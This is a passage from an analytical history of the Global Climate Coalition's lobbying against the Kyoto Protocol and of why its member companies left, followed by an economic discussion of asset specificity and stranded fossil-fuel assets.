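The Global Climate Coalition (GCC) had lost the argument among the governments that commissioned the IPCC's report, but its campaign may have been more useful in Washington, where many senators could still treat the question as open. In 1997, Senator Chuck Hagel of Nebraska opened a Senate debate on the climate negotiations by entering into the record an article by Fred Singer, a prominent critic of Santer and the IPCC. According to the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel then quoted Patrick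 Michaels, Richard Lindzen and John Christy, three scientists whose doubts the GCC had publicized for years.

### Cost studies

The GCC published its first economic study on July 14, 1989, two weeks before it first testified. The study predicted that cutting carbon emissions 20 percent by 2000, as a bill in Congress proposed, would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. In June 1998 the coalition circulated an estimate by the forecasting firm WEFA that the Kyoto Protocol would cost a family of four $2,700. That August a trade newspaper used another GCC-sponsored study to warn of economic losses of up to $120 billion, while the White House put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion.

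Brulle says these studies exaggerated the cost of cutting emissions and played down the damage from warming. Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote several of them, later said he and his colleagues had deliberately not examined the cost of failing to act. A study that leaves out a policy's benefits can be a poor guide to whether the policy is worth having, even if it estimates the cost correctly.

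The warnings about cost did have some basis. USA Today's *Ex-Clinton Aides Admit Kyoto Treaty Flawed* (June 2001) reported that economists from the Clinton White House now thought compliance would be more expensive than they had believed in office. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, shared the coalition's concern and estimated that the treaty would eliminate between 1.25 million and 1.5 million jobs.

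### The 1997 advertising campaign

The GCC hired the public relations firm E. Bruce Harrison after Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992. Harrison had made his name in the chemical industry's fight against Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on the dangers of pesticides. In 1995 the firm planned to focus on the districts of key members of Congress, recruiting business leaders and seeking news coverage there. It also wanted to find an independent economist to make the coalition's case in the media.

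In September 1997 the GCC and several trade associations set up a separate organization, the Global Climate Information Project, to run the largest campaign. It spent $13 million on advertising before the Kyoto conference. This was more than the GCC's recorded spending over eight years, so the coalition's own accounts greatly understate the money behind its position. The main slogan was "It's not global and it won't work." The advertisements also warned that gasoline would cost 50 cents more a gallon, although DeSmog notes that the government had not proposed any such tax.

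O'Keefe later said the campaign had been very successful in turning the public against the treaty. He had an interest in saying so, and the advertisements started two months after the Senate took its position.

The coalition tried to raise money for another campaign after Kyoto, but most member companies thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway. A former GCC official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there". This fits Olson's condition, since a company gains little by paying to defeat a treaty that is already very unlikely to pass.

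### Lobbying and the Byrd-Hagel resolution

The GCC lobbied both the officials who negotiated climate treaties and the senators who would have to approve them. It met senior US officials at least ten times in 1996 and 1997, and the State Department asked for its views before the Geneva conference. Twenty-eight people attended that conference under the coalition's name. According to the Climate Investigations Center, another 17 from member companies registered under eight other organizations, so other delegates could not easily tell how many of the business groups were working together.

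O'Keefe recalled that the coalition met with members of Congress every week. It worked with Hagel and Senator Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, to gather support for a resolution on the coming treaty. The Senate adopted the resolution 95 to 0 on July 25, 1997.

In *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the U.S. Senate resolved that the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited developed countries' emissions without also giving developing countries "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so it showed negotiators which terms would fail there.

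The Senate's first condition was almost impossible to meet because governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the next treaty would place no new commitments on developing countries. The Senate was also asking for more than the Montreal Protocol had required, since that protocol gave developing countries a ten-year delay. A climate treaty with the same delay would probably have failed the "same compliance period" test.

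Senators seriously disagreed about climate science, but they could vote unanimously for the resolution because supporting it did not require accepting any of the GCC's scientific claims. Hagel told the Senate that scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem. Byrd said he believed that human activity was warming the planet and that this justified "taking some action and taking it now". He wanted China, India and other large developing countries to make binding commitments, though their limits could be modest at first and depend on their level of development. Wendell Ford, a Democrat from Kentucky, worried about coal miners and about factories moving abroad.

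### What the members knew

The GCC's own scientific advisers had told it that the basic science was sound. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist and co-chairman of the science committee, drafted a primer on climate change for the coalition. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes him as writing that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions on climate, was "well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed the theories of the best-known skeptics and found that they "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account.

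Members removed the section on skeptics before releasing the primer. In the same month that Bernstein called the work of Lindzen and Michaels "not convincing", the coalition cited both men in its public bulletin. The draft became public only because lawyers obtained it in lawsuits car dealers brought over state emission rules.

Brulle says the document shows that human-driven climate change was an established fact, but the passages quoted from it don't go quite that far. Bernstein accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet and wrote of the *potential* impact of human emissions. He also listed uncertainties that industry could still emphasize. A company could accept all of this and honestly doubt that warming had already begun or would be severe. It is much harder to defend the coalition's decision to promote theories that its own adviser had examined and rejected.

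Exxon, a member of the coalition, had been studying the problem for much longer. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested its forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these with their own models, mostly in collaboration with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

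The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They ran two tests because a forecast can misjudge either how the climate responds to greenhouse gases or how much of these gases people will emit. One test compared predicted and actual warming per decade, and the other compared warming relative to the change in the heat that greenhouse gases trap. A projection passed if its difference from the observed trend was within the margin of statistical error. Some documents included high and low scenarios, so the researchers also did a count that treated each set of scenarios as one projection.

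| Projections consistent with observed warming | Counting every scenario | Counting each set once |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming relative to trapped heat | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as those of government and university scientists. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures will not change. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent for warming over time. Hansen's 1988 forecasts, which had alarmed industry, scored between 38 and 66 percent. Company scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported a discernible human influence on climate in 1995.

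Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to divest from them, but anyone can check the comparison against the temperature record. A more important limit is that nobody in 1990, including Exxon's managers, could know which models would turn out to be right. Some of this work was also public, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers. The study does show that Exxon's public statements expressed much more doubt than its scientists' work. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although Exxon's own scientists had been making them for about two decades.

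Good internal science is evidently not enough to make a company accept controls. DuPont's managers changed the company's position on CFCs within months of its scientists' forecasts in 1986. Exxon's scientists produced warnings of comparable quality, but the company joined the campaign against emission limits.

### API's 1998 plan

In April 1998, four months after the Kyoto conference, someone leaked API's plan for a campaign about climate science. According to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*, representatives of Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several conservative and libertarian organizations had drawn up the plan, which had a budget of several million dollars over several years.

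The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* aimed to have a majority of Americans recognize "significant uncertainties" in climate science. It proposed measuring progress by surveying public opinion before the campaign and at intervals during it, and defined victory as these uncertainties becoming part of the "conventional wisdom". The campaign would target journalists, policymakers and teachers. The plan also proposed a Global Climate Science Data Center in Washington, set up as a nonprofit educational foundation with respected climate scientists as advisers. Companies and trade associations with a stake in the issue would lend the center its first staff.

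The plan is good evidence of what these organizations wanted, but it does not show that they carried it out. The leak may have made the plan harder to carry out, since a member of the House was criticizing it by the end of the month. Brulle found no sign of a major public relations campaign in 1998 by the GCC or the Global Climate Information Project, although API and its partners could have acted without them.

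### How much difference the coalition made

Brulle argues that the GCC was important in obstructing climate action, and notes that the US government imposed no limits on carbon emissions while the coalition existed. But several other coalitions, companies and think tanks were working toward the same end. A public relations firm claimed to have "turned the tide" of press coverage, but it was advertising its services. The coalition's record on the main decisions of the period, most of which Brulle describes, was mixed.

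| Year | Decision | What the coalition wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UN climate convention | No binding limits | As it wanted |
| 1993 | Clinton's national climate plan | Voluntary measures only | As it wanted |
| 1995 | Berlin mandate for a new treaty | No binding limits | Defeat |
| 1996 | Governments' response to the IPCC | Rejection of the human-influence finding | Defeat |
| 1997 | Byrd-Hagel resolution | Strict conditions on any treaty | As it wanted |
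| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | No binding limits | Defeat |
| 2001 | US position on Kyoto | Rejection | As it wanted |

The coalition got what it wanted when the decision depended mainly on Washington, as with the 1992 convention, which left out binding limits because the United States insisted. It lost when other governments could go ahead without American agreement. This pattern could mean that the coalition influenced American politicians, or that they were reluctant for their own reasons and the coalition simply agreed with them. The Clinton administration was divided in 1997 between officials who wanted to lead on climate and those worried about the economic cost, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2009).

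The most quoted evidence of the coalition's influence is a line in a government briefing from June 2001: "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." POTUS is the president of the United States, then George W. Bush. Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting* shows that a State Department official wrote the line as a suggestion for what Paula Dobriansky, the department's under secretary for global affairs, might say to the coalition on June 21, three months after Bush rejected the treaty. Brulle instead connects it to a meeting with White House staff. The line is weak evidence of why Bush rejected Kyoto, because diplomats like to tell visitors that their advice mattered, and the same briefing had Dobriansky ask the coalition what alternatives it would support.

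In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), dated March 13, Bush said he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These were the two Byrd-Hagel conditions, and he was replying to a letter from Hagel and three other senators. His treasury secretary had made a similar case two weeks earlier in *Global Climate Change* (O'Neill, 2001). O'Neill told Bush that warming could be "a very big problem", but he calculated that Kyoto would delay the greenhouse gas level expected in 2050 by only 11 years, to 2061. The United States would have to cut its energy use more than 30 percent below the projected level. O'Neill blamed both problems on the exemption for developing countries.

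In the same letter, Bush abandoned a campaign promise to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. The influence of lobbying is easier to see in this decision than in his opposition to Kyoto, because he changed his position on power plants but wrote of his opposition to Kyoto as something the senators already knew. ABC News' *Bush Reverses Course on Carbon Dioxide* (2001) reported that the reversal followed "furious lobbying from the coal industry", though that lobbying did not necessarily come from the GCC.

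The Senate vote was probably too lopsided for the coalition to have been decisive. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, so if everyone who backed the Byrd-Hagel resolution would also have voted against Kyoto, the coalition would have needed to be responsible for at least 62 of the 95 votes to change the result. The real number is lower, because some supporters, including Byrd, wanted a treaty and might have accepted a compromise. But with the unions opposed and coal-state Democrats worried about jobs, Kyoto would most likely have failed in the Senate even without the coalition. The coalition may have mattered more in 1993, when Clinton was choosing between mandatory and voluntary domestic measures and was not constrained by a Senate resolution.

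The two explanations also overlap, because the coalition had argued for including developing countries since 1990 and had helped gather votes for the resolution. Senators' letters and office records from before 1997 could help separate them. If senators, including some whom the GCC had not approached, began to object soon after the Berlin conference exempted developing countries, the exemption itself was probably the main cause. If they objected after the coalition's visits and used its wording, lobbying would have mattered more. Drafts of Bush's March letter and records of who met his advisers in the weeks before it would be more useful evidence about his decision than the compliment written in June, which does not show what he had heard by March.

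## Why companies left the Global Climate Coalition and how it ended

When President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, the Global Climate Coalition had no company members left. BP, Shell, Ford, General Motors and others had resigned over the previous five years, and from March 2000 the coalition admitted only trade associations. Most of the best-known companies that left kept opposing the protocol, although environmental groups treated each resignation as a sign that business was giving up its opposition to climate policy.

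### Who left and when

| Company | When it left | Reason it gave | Position on Kyoto at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | October 1996 | Explained its new view of the science in May 1997 | Treaty not yet written |
| Shell | April 1998 | "Irreconcilable" differences over emission targets | Supported the targets |
| Ford | December 1999 | Membership hurt its credibility on the environment | Opposed |
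| DaimlerChrysler | January 2000 | Preferred to speak for itself or through broader groups | Opposed, according to the coalition |
| Texaco | By March 10, 2000 | Much the same as DaimlerChrysler | No fundamental disagreement with the coalition |
| General Motors | March 13, 2000 | "More of a global focus" | Opposed |

Sources disagree only about when BP left. Brulle puts its exit in October 1996, relying on Jeremy Leggett's book *The Carbon War*. *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?* (van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies, 2001), a business school case study that drew on interviews with oil executives, also gives 1996. DeSmog gives 1997, but it lists the same year for Ford, Texaco and General Motors, which is clearly wrong. The confusion probably comes from a May 1997 speech at Stanford University in which BP's chief executive, John Browne,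 publicly broke with the rest of the oil industry.

The White House's *Climate Change Update* (2000) dates the departure of "BP/Amoco" even later, to the two years before January 2000. Amoco, which merged with BP in 1998, had itself been an early member of the coalition, so this may refer to Amoco's membership. October 1996 is the best-supported date for BP's own departure, although neither of the accounts that give 1996 cites an announcement BP made at the time.

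Shell's exit is much better documented. Shell belonged to the coalition through its American subsidiary, Shell Oil. After the Kyoto conference, the parent group supported the treaty's targets while its subsidiary still paid dues to a coalition that rejected them. On April 21, 1998, Mark Moody-Stuart, chairman of one of Shell's two parent companies, announced that Shell would not renew its subscription. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (1998), he said Shell had discussed targets with other members before Kyoto and had written to the coalition afterwards to say it disagreed. The company's report that year, quoted in Climate Files' *1998 Shell Sustainability report*, described the two sides' views as "too far apart". A 1998 White House memo quoted the Washington Post as saying Shell had "dealt a blow" to the oil industry's fight against the treaty.

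Five more companies left between early December 1999 and mid-March 2000: the four in the table and Southern Company, then the largest American electric utility. Dunn noted in *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out* that their departures left the coalition with no carmakers and only two oil producers. American Electric Power had left before Ford, according to IndustryWeek's *Environmentalists Cheer Ford's Exit From Pro-Industry Climate Group*, and Sunoco and Dow Chemical had left by January 2000.

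Unlike Shell, the companies that left later still seemed to agree with the coalition. After Ford left, the Global Climate Coalition (1999) said on December 6, 1999, that its position and Ford's "remain identical". A month later the Global Climate Coalition (2000) made the same claim about DaimlerChrysler. The coalition had an interest in playing down its losses, but other companies' statements support its account. Ford still opposed Kyoto because the treaty largely exempted developing countries. A General Motors spokesman said its withdrawal "really doesn't reflect any change in our position", according to CorpWatch's *General Motors Quits Global Warming Lobby Group*. Texaco told the coalition that it had no fundamental difference of opinion but wanted to speak through broader organizations, according to Upstream's *Texaco quits anti-Kyoto lobby group* (2000).

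### Why leave a group you agree with?

The coalition's dues were trivial for a carmaker or an oil company, so the companies did not leave to save money. The low dues also meant that even modest harm to a company's reputation could outweigh the benefits of membership, and by the late 1990s several things had made membership more damaging.

One reason companies left was the coalition's position on the science. In 1995 the IPCC found a discernible human influence on the climate. The coalition still maintained, in a November 1996 overview quoted by DeSmog, that "most, if not all" of the observed warming was part of a natural trend that had begun about 400 years earlier. Brulle thinks this increasingly implausible stance began to split the membership. In May 1997 Browne told his Stanford audience that there was "an effective consensus among the world's leading scientists" about human influence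 on the climate, though he acknowledged large remaining uncertainties. In an adapted version of the speech, *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says* (1997), he argued that companies should consider policy once society took the possibility of climate change seriously, without waiting for conclusive proof.

The IPCC's report can help explain why BP left in 1996. It explains less well why other companies left four years later, although DaimlerChrysler cited growing evidence of warming when it withdrew. The science seems to have influenced these companies more slowly, by making membership in the coalition embarrassing.

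Environmental groups tried to make membership in the coalition more embarrassing. Ozone Action, a Washington group that wanted stricter limits on greenhouse gases, campaigned for companies to quit. Ford was an easy target because its chairman had already conceded that global warming required action. According to a press report from the time, *Ford Withdraws From Global Climate Coalition*, environmentalists doubted that the company had changed much and demanded that it leave the coalition. The coalition blamed Ford's decision to withdraw on a "campaign of misinformation" by Ozone Action and similar groups. This explanation suited the coalition because it implied that Ford had no real objection to its work, but it also credited Ozone Action with considerable influence.

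Activists also used shareholder resolutions, which put a company's climate policy to a vote at its annual meeting. Before Exxon and Mobil merged, a resolution asking each company what it was doing about global warming and what liabilities shareholders might face won 5.4 percent of the vote at Exxon and 5.18 percent at Mobil. In the first week of January 2000, 42 religious and environmental organizations launched a campaign of such resolutions, aimed mainly at ExxonMobil but also at nine other companies. Texaco, Southern Company and General Motors, three of those nine, had left the coalition by mid-March.

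Votes of around 5 percent could not force managers to do anything, so any influence must have come mostly from publicity. The timing is only suggestive. Ford had left before the campaign began, DaimlerChrysler was not on the list, and most of the listed companies did not leave that winter. ExxonMobil faced more of this pressure than anyone else and did not change course. Brian Flannery, who managed ExxonMobil's science strategy, answered "No" when van den Hove and colleagues asked him whether the company's position on climate was affecting its business.

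Ford had more to lose with customers and governments. In 1997 it invested $420 million in a partnership to develop fuel cells, which can power a car with electricity made from hydrogen. It was also a founding member of a California fuel cell project alongside state and federal agencies. At the Detroit auto show in January 2000, it displayed a prototype hybrid that it said would travel nearly 80 miles on a gallon of gasoline. Advertising this work was awkward while belonging to a group known for disputing that climate change was a problem. In a press release that April, carried by The Auto Channel (2000), Ford called its membership an impediment to moving forward "credibly with its environmental agenda".

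Companies with large foreign operations also had to deal with governments that took Kyoto seriously. Klaus Kohlhase, BP's senior environmental adviser, listed government pressure among the reasons for its new strategy and said the treaty had already had a major impact on European industry. He also cited the company's reputation, the views of its staff and the need to keep customers if the oil market shrank. Texaco wrote in its resignation letter that, as a global company, it recognized the debate went well beyond the American economy. The coalition attributed DaimlerChrysler's exit to a different "European business culture" and said it had been pleasantly surprised that the company stayed for a year after Daimler-Benz took over Chrysler.

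Leaving could also be good publicity. Bernard Tramier, who ran environmental policy at the French oil company TotalFinaElf, remarked that some companies had "achieved great benefits by conspicuously leaving this coalition". His company had never joined, and he may have resented the praise its competitors received for leaving. But his point fits the carmakers, which got credit for resigning without having to support a binding limit.

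### The rival group

Companies that wanted a more moderate voice on climate could join the Business Environmental Leadership Council, which the Pew Center on Global Climate Change had organized. By January 2000 it had 21 members, including DuPont, Boeing, Sunoco and Enron, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming*. Members accepted that scientists knew enough to justify action and agreed that businesses should set and meet their own emission targets.

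The council gave companies an alternative to the coalition, but it explains few of the departures. BP left the coalition well before the Pew Center opened in 1998, and joined the council later. None of the five companies that left in the winter of 1999–2000 had tried to join the council or a similar group by the time Dunn wrote, although DaimlerChrysler and Texaco had talked about working through "broader-based" organizations. Miller's *Global Climate Coalition Disbands*, a trade magazine report on the closure, describes companies as resigning and shifting to softer groups such as Pew. That is true of BP and Sunoco but misleading about the carmakers.

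### Members without companies

General Motors told the coalition on Monday, March 13, 2000, that it was leaving. The next day the coalition announced that only trade associations could be members, effective immediately. Its press release, *GCC announces 2nd phase of strategic restructuring* (2000), quoted executive director Glenn Kelly complaining that critics had "tried to make the GCC the issue" to avoid debating Kyoto. The release described the change as the second stage of a plan already under way, and the coalition had held a news conference on its new policy agenda the week before. It may well have been planning the change for some time, though losing so many well-known companies also gave it good reason to want the change.

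Under the new structure, no company belonged to the coalition, so environmentalists lost the main target of their campaign and could no longer demand that a company quit. DeSmog suggests that the arrangement gave supporters some protection from public ridicule. The coalition also said it would continue to welcome support from "like-minded organizations" that were not members.

Because trade associations were also members, a company could resign from the coalition without losing its representation. Shell left in 1998 but stayed in its trade association, API, which was one of the coalition's 15 remaining members when the coalition closed. Shell could truthfully say it had left while API continued to work with the coalition against a treaty whose targets Shell supported. The coal and utility industries also had associations in the coalition from the beginning.

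Belonging to API did not necessarily mean endorsing its climate lobbying. TotalFinaElf was a member too, and Tramier defended this as normal for any company with oil operations in the United States. This was a reasonable defense, because a trade association does many other things for its members. But those other services also made the associations durable opponents of climate policy. In Olson's terms, they were private benefits that companies wanted anyway, and a company that quit over climate would have lost them. A company that left the GCC gave up almost nothing by comparison, so the GCC was easier to leave.

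### Did the coalition fail or finish its work?

The coalition went quiet in the summer of 2001 and announced its "deactivation" the following January. Brulle dates the announcement to January 29, 2002, citing a trade newspaper from that day, but it must have come slightly earlier, since DeSmog lists an article headlined "RIP: Global Climate Coalition" from January 25.

"We feel like we've achieved our goal," the coalition's spokesman, Frank Maisano, said in National Journal's *K Street For February 9, 2002* (2002), referring to the American rejection of Kyoto. In its closing statement the coalition said that it had "served its purpose" by helping to change national policy on warming, and that the Bush administration would soon announce a plan based on new technology. Environmentalists, however, told National Journal that the coalition had lost its most important supporters as companies moved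 toward more moderate positions.

The departures seem to have weakened the coalition, whose spending fell from over $2 million in 1997 to around $550,000 in 2001. But members could also have been losing interest in a treaty the Senate seemed sure to block. One coalition official told Brulle that many American companies had "turned their attention elsewhere". That would explain why they stopped valuing the coalition, but a company that had only lost interest could have let its membership lapse quietly. Ford and DaimlerChrysler gave public reasons for leaving, which suggests that they wanted people to know.

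The claim of success is also oversimplified. In July 2001, four months after Bush rejected Kyoto, the coalition submitted a statement to the Senate opposing a bill to limit emissions from power plants. That bill was still pending when the coalition closed. Other countries could also still bring Kyoto into effect without the United States. Van den Hove and colleagues explain that the treaty needed the support of developed countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36 percent, which left 64 percent among the others. Russia had more than 17 percent, so its support became essential, and the treaty took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it.

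Each explanation works best for a different stage of the coalition's decline. Resignations ended it as an alliance of companies by March 2000, but the smaller group of trade associations lasted until its main objective in Washington was secure. The resignations alone probably did not end the coalition, since the associations kept it going for another year. The associations could also close it in 2002 without giving up their lobbying, because API and the others could continue under their own names.

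DuPont's change of position on CFCs had much more effect on policy than the departures from the coalition did. DuPont endorsed international limits a year before the Montreal Protocol and gave officials an estimate of how soon substitutes could be ready, which helped shape the negotiations. BP's exit and Browne's speech also came before the Kyoto conference, but two months after the speech the Senate voted 95 to 0 for conditions that the treaty would not meet. Shell supported the targets only after governments had agreed on them. By the time Ford and General Motors left, the treaty's terms had been settled for two years, and both companies still wanted the United States to reject it.

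## How assets at risk shape a company's position

After Texaco left the Global Climate Coalition, it still owned oil fields that a strict limit on carbon dioxide would have made less valuable. How much a rule costs a company depends partly on whether its property has other uses.

In economics, asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when its owner moves it from its present use to the next best one. An offshore oil platform is highly specific because it can do little except produce oil, while a delivery truck has low specificity because almost any business can use it. A stranded asset is one that loses its value before the end of its expected life because policy, technology or demand changes. Highly specific assets are the easiest to strand because their owners have few other uses for them.

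### What a rule costs an owner

An owner's loss from a rule can be written as:

Loss = present value of the profits the asset would have earned − its value in the next best use

The profits at risk are what the owner would have earned without the rule, after paying running costs such as wages and repairs. Money already spent on building the asset does not count, because it is gone whether or not the rule passes. Losing an old plant can therefore still be expensive, even if its owner recovered the construction cost long ago.

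The owner has to discount these profits because a dollar in the future is worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 6 percent a year, $100 million due in one year is worth about $94 million now, and $100 million due in 30 years is worth about $17 million. The present value is the sum of the discounted profits for every remaining year.

The next best use might be making a different chemical in the same plant or selling the equipment. If a plant would have earned $100 million in present value and would earn $70 million after conversion, the loss is $30 million. An oil field has almost no other use, so its owner loses nearly the full value of its expected earnings.

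An owner who sells early enough can escape the loss, but only by passing it to someone else. Colgan, Green and Hale point out in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021) that selling a coal mine at full price only changes who has a reason to defend it.

### When fighting pays

A company facing a possible rule can fight it or negotiate its terms. On a simple account, it fights when:

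p × V + (1 − p) × W − C > N + S

V is the value of the business with no rule, and p is the company's chance of preventing the rule. W is what the company has left if it fights and loses, including anything it can then earn from substitutes. C is the cost of the campaign. Under a negotiated rule, N is the value of the existing business, and S is what the company expects to earn from substitutes after paying to develop them.

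A company profits from substitutes only when there is a rule because, as with CFCs, the substitutes could not otherwise compete. A company that fights a rule and loses usually ends up worse off than if it had accepted controls, since it may face harsher terms and competitors that prepared earlier.

The table applies this to an invented chemical firm with a small product line and a promising substitute, and to an invented oil producer with long-lived reserves. The numbers are also invented, and both companies have the same chance of winning.

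| Invented example | Chemical firm | Oil producer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a rule | $20 million a year for 10 years | $2 billion a year for 30 years |
| Present value at 6 percent (V) | $147 million | $27.5 billion |
| Chance of preventing the rule (p) | 40% | 40% |
| Value after fighting and losing (W) | $60 million | $12 billion |
| Cost of the campaign (C) | $5 million | $100 million |
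| **Expected value of fighting** | **$90 million** | **$18.1 billion** |
| Existing business under a negotiated rule (N) | $80 million | $15 billion |
| Substitutes (S) | $120 million | $1 billion |
| **Value of negotiating** | **$200 million** | **$16 billion** |
| Better choice | Negotiate | Fight |

The chemical firm should negotiate even if it is certain to win, because victory would leave it with $142 million after campaign costs, less than it would get by negotiating. Suppose substitutes provide half of the $60 million it would keep after losing. Without those earnings, negotiating would be worth $80 million, and the firm should fight if its chance of winning is above about 47 percent.

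DuPont's change of position on CFCs roughly fits this rule. By 1986 its managers expected strict US regulation, which lowered p. An international limit would also bind foreign competitors, which would raise S.

The oil producer should fight whenever its chance of winning is above about 26 percent. A government could change that choice by making the negotiated rule a little more than $2 billion better for the company, for example with compensation or a slower timetable.

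Which side a company takes depends on how much it can keep or replace under the rule, compared with its odds of stopping the rule. The size of the loss does not decide this by itself. The chemical firm would still negotiate if all its figures were a thousand times larger. As Olson's condition implies, size matters more for whether a campaign is worth its cost. Colgan and colleagues cite a 2019 report that BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total together spent more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. If these companies had $70 billion at risk, a year of that spending would pay for itself by saving 0.3 percent of that amount.

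Delay is also valuable. The first ten years of the hypothetical oil producer's profits have a present value of $14.7 billion, more than half the total for all 30 years. A company can therefore gain from a campaign it expects to lose eventually, as long as the campaign delays controls long enough.

### What CFC producers and oil companies had at risk

CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company had little to lose from limits on them, and it stood to gain from selling substitutes. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes Joseph Glass, the director of DuPont's Freon division, saying that companies sold $3 billion of CFCs worldwide and that regulation was about to eliminate 70 percent of that. Glass saw a very large market in replacing those roughly $2.1 billion in sales.

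Controls could make even CFCs, the old product, more profitable for a while. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont executives realized that limiting the supply of CFCs would raise their price. Michael Parr, a DuPont advocacy manager, said that companies in this industry "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Scarcity of the old product raises N in the decision rule.

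Oil companies are much less able than CFC producers to switch to other products. Colgan and colleagues describe oil companies' capital as reserves, drilling technology and refineries that have value only if fossil fuel production continues. DuPont could close its CFC plants and remain a large chemical company, but an oil company that stopped producing oil would have to become a different business.

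In the 2022 article *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, Semieniuk, Holden and eight colleagues estimated what the owners of oil and gas fields could lose. They used a database of 43,439 existing and potential production sites, with the price each site needs to break even. They modeled the profits these sites would earn in two cases. In the first, investors were right to expect about 3.5°C of warming. In the second, the European Union and East Asian countries met their net-zero targets, and warming was about 2°C. In the second case, people buy less oil and gas, prices fall, and the more expensive fields become unprofitable.

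The difference in profits over 15 years, discounted at 6 percent, came to $1.4 trillion. This is close to the loss defined above, assuming an oil field's next best use is worth nothing. The estimate leaves out profits after 2036, so it may understate what owners of very long-lived reserves have at stake.

The loss would leave 239 companies insolvent because it exceeded their shareholders' equity, which is what would remain for shareholders after a company paid its debts. Together, these companies' losses exceeded their equity by $129 billion. This gives shareholders an extra reason to fight climate policy, because they keep the gains if the campaign succeeds, while creditors bear much of the additional loss if it fails.

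Later estimates are larger, mostly because they count different things. *Stranding* (Alexander, 2025) summarizes one from the UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association, a group of investors. *The stranded assets of O&G companies* (Rius-Taberner, Orta Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examines the reserves that companies would have to leave in the ground to limit warming to 1.5°C. The largest figures come from a study led by Henry Chen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and reported by MIT News.

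| Estimate | What it counts | Policy or warming assumed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semieniuk and Holden | Lost oil and gas profits over 15 years | A shift from 3.5°C to 2°C | $1.4 trillion |
| Alexander | Oil, gas and coal reserves and related investments, to 2040 | Current policies and countries' stated plans and targets | $2.28 trillion |
| Rius-Taberner and colleagues | Capital already invested in oil and gas, and the current net value of reserves | A 1.5°C limit | $4.9 trillion |
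| MIT News | Value of untapped fossil fuel output, to 2050 | Two climate policies, each compared with no policy | $21.5–30.6 trillion |

The estimates measure different things, so the increase from $1.4 trillion to $30 trillion does not show a growing loss. The second adds coal, and the third uses a stricter climate target and counts money already spent. The last values the untapped fuel itself, a much broader measure than producers' lost profits. Lost profit is the most useful of these measures for predicting what companies will do, because it is what a successful campaign against climate policy would save.

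### Who bears the losses

Semieniuk and Holden also traced the $1.4 trillion loss from the oil fields to the people and governments that ultimately own them, through a network of almost 1.8 million companies. Fields in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accounted for 39 percent of the loss, but owners in those countries bore about 55 percent. Britain's share grew ninefold when the researchers counted by company headquarters rather than field location. Worldwide, governments bore 34 percent of the loss and private individuals more than half.

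This wide ownership worries some governments because pension funds hold oil shares. Semieniuk, Chancel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Potential pension fund losses should not deter high-income countries* that the problem is manageable. They combined the 2022 estimates with data on who owns financial assets, assuming that each wealth group held oil and gas shares in proportion to its total financial assets. Of roughly $350 billion in US losses, the richest 10 percent of people would bear two-thirds and the poorest half only 3.5 percent. Compensating the poorest half would cost about $12 billion in the United States and $9 billion in Europe. *UK Economy Heading for $141 Billion Loss* (Hartley, 2025), a press release on the investors' association study, puts pension funds' share of Britain's loss at 13 percent.

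The wealthiest 1 percent would lose less than 1 percent of their net wealth, according to Semieniuk and colleagues. A shareholder with money in many industries therefore has much less reason to fight climate policy than the managers of an oil company, whose jobs and business depend on one product. Compensating poorer savers could be good policy, but it would not change the company's incentives unless some of the money reached the company.

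Workers and suppliers have a stake too. Semieniuk and Holden found that the lost revenue that would have gone to them averaged four times the lost profit. This helps explain why oil and coal companies can find allies among unions and local politicians who own no shares.

### A contest between two kinds of owners

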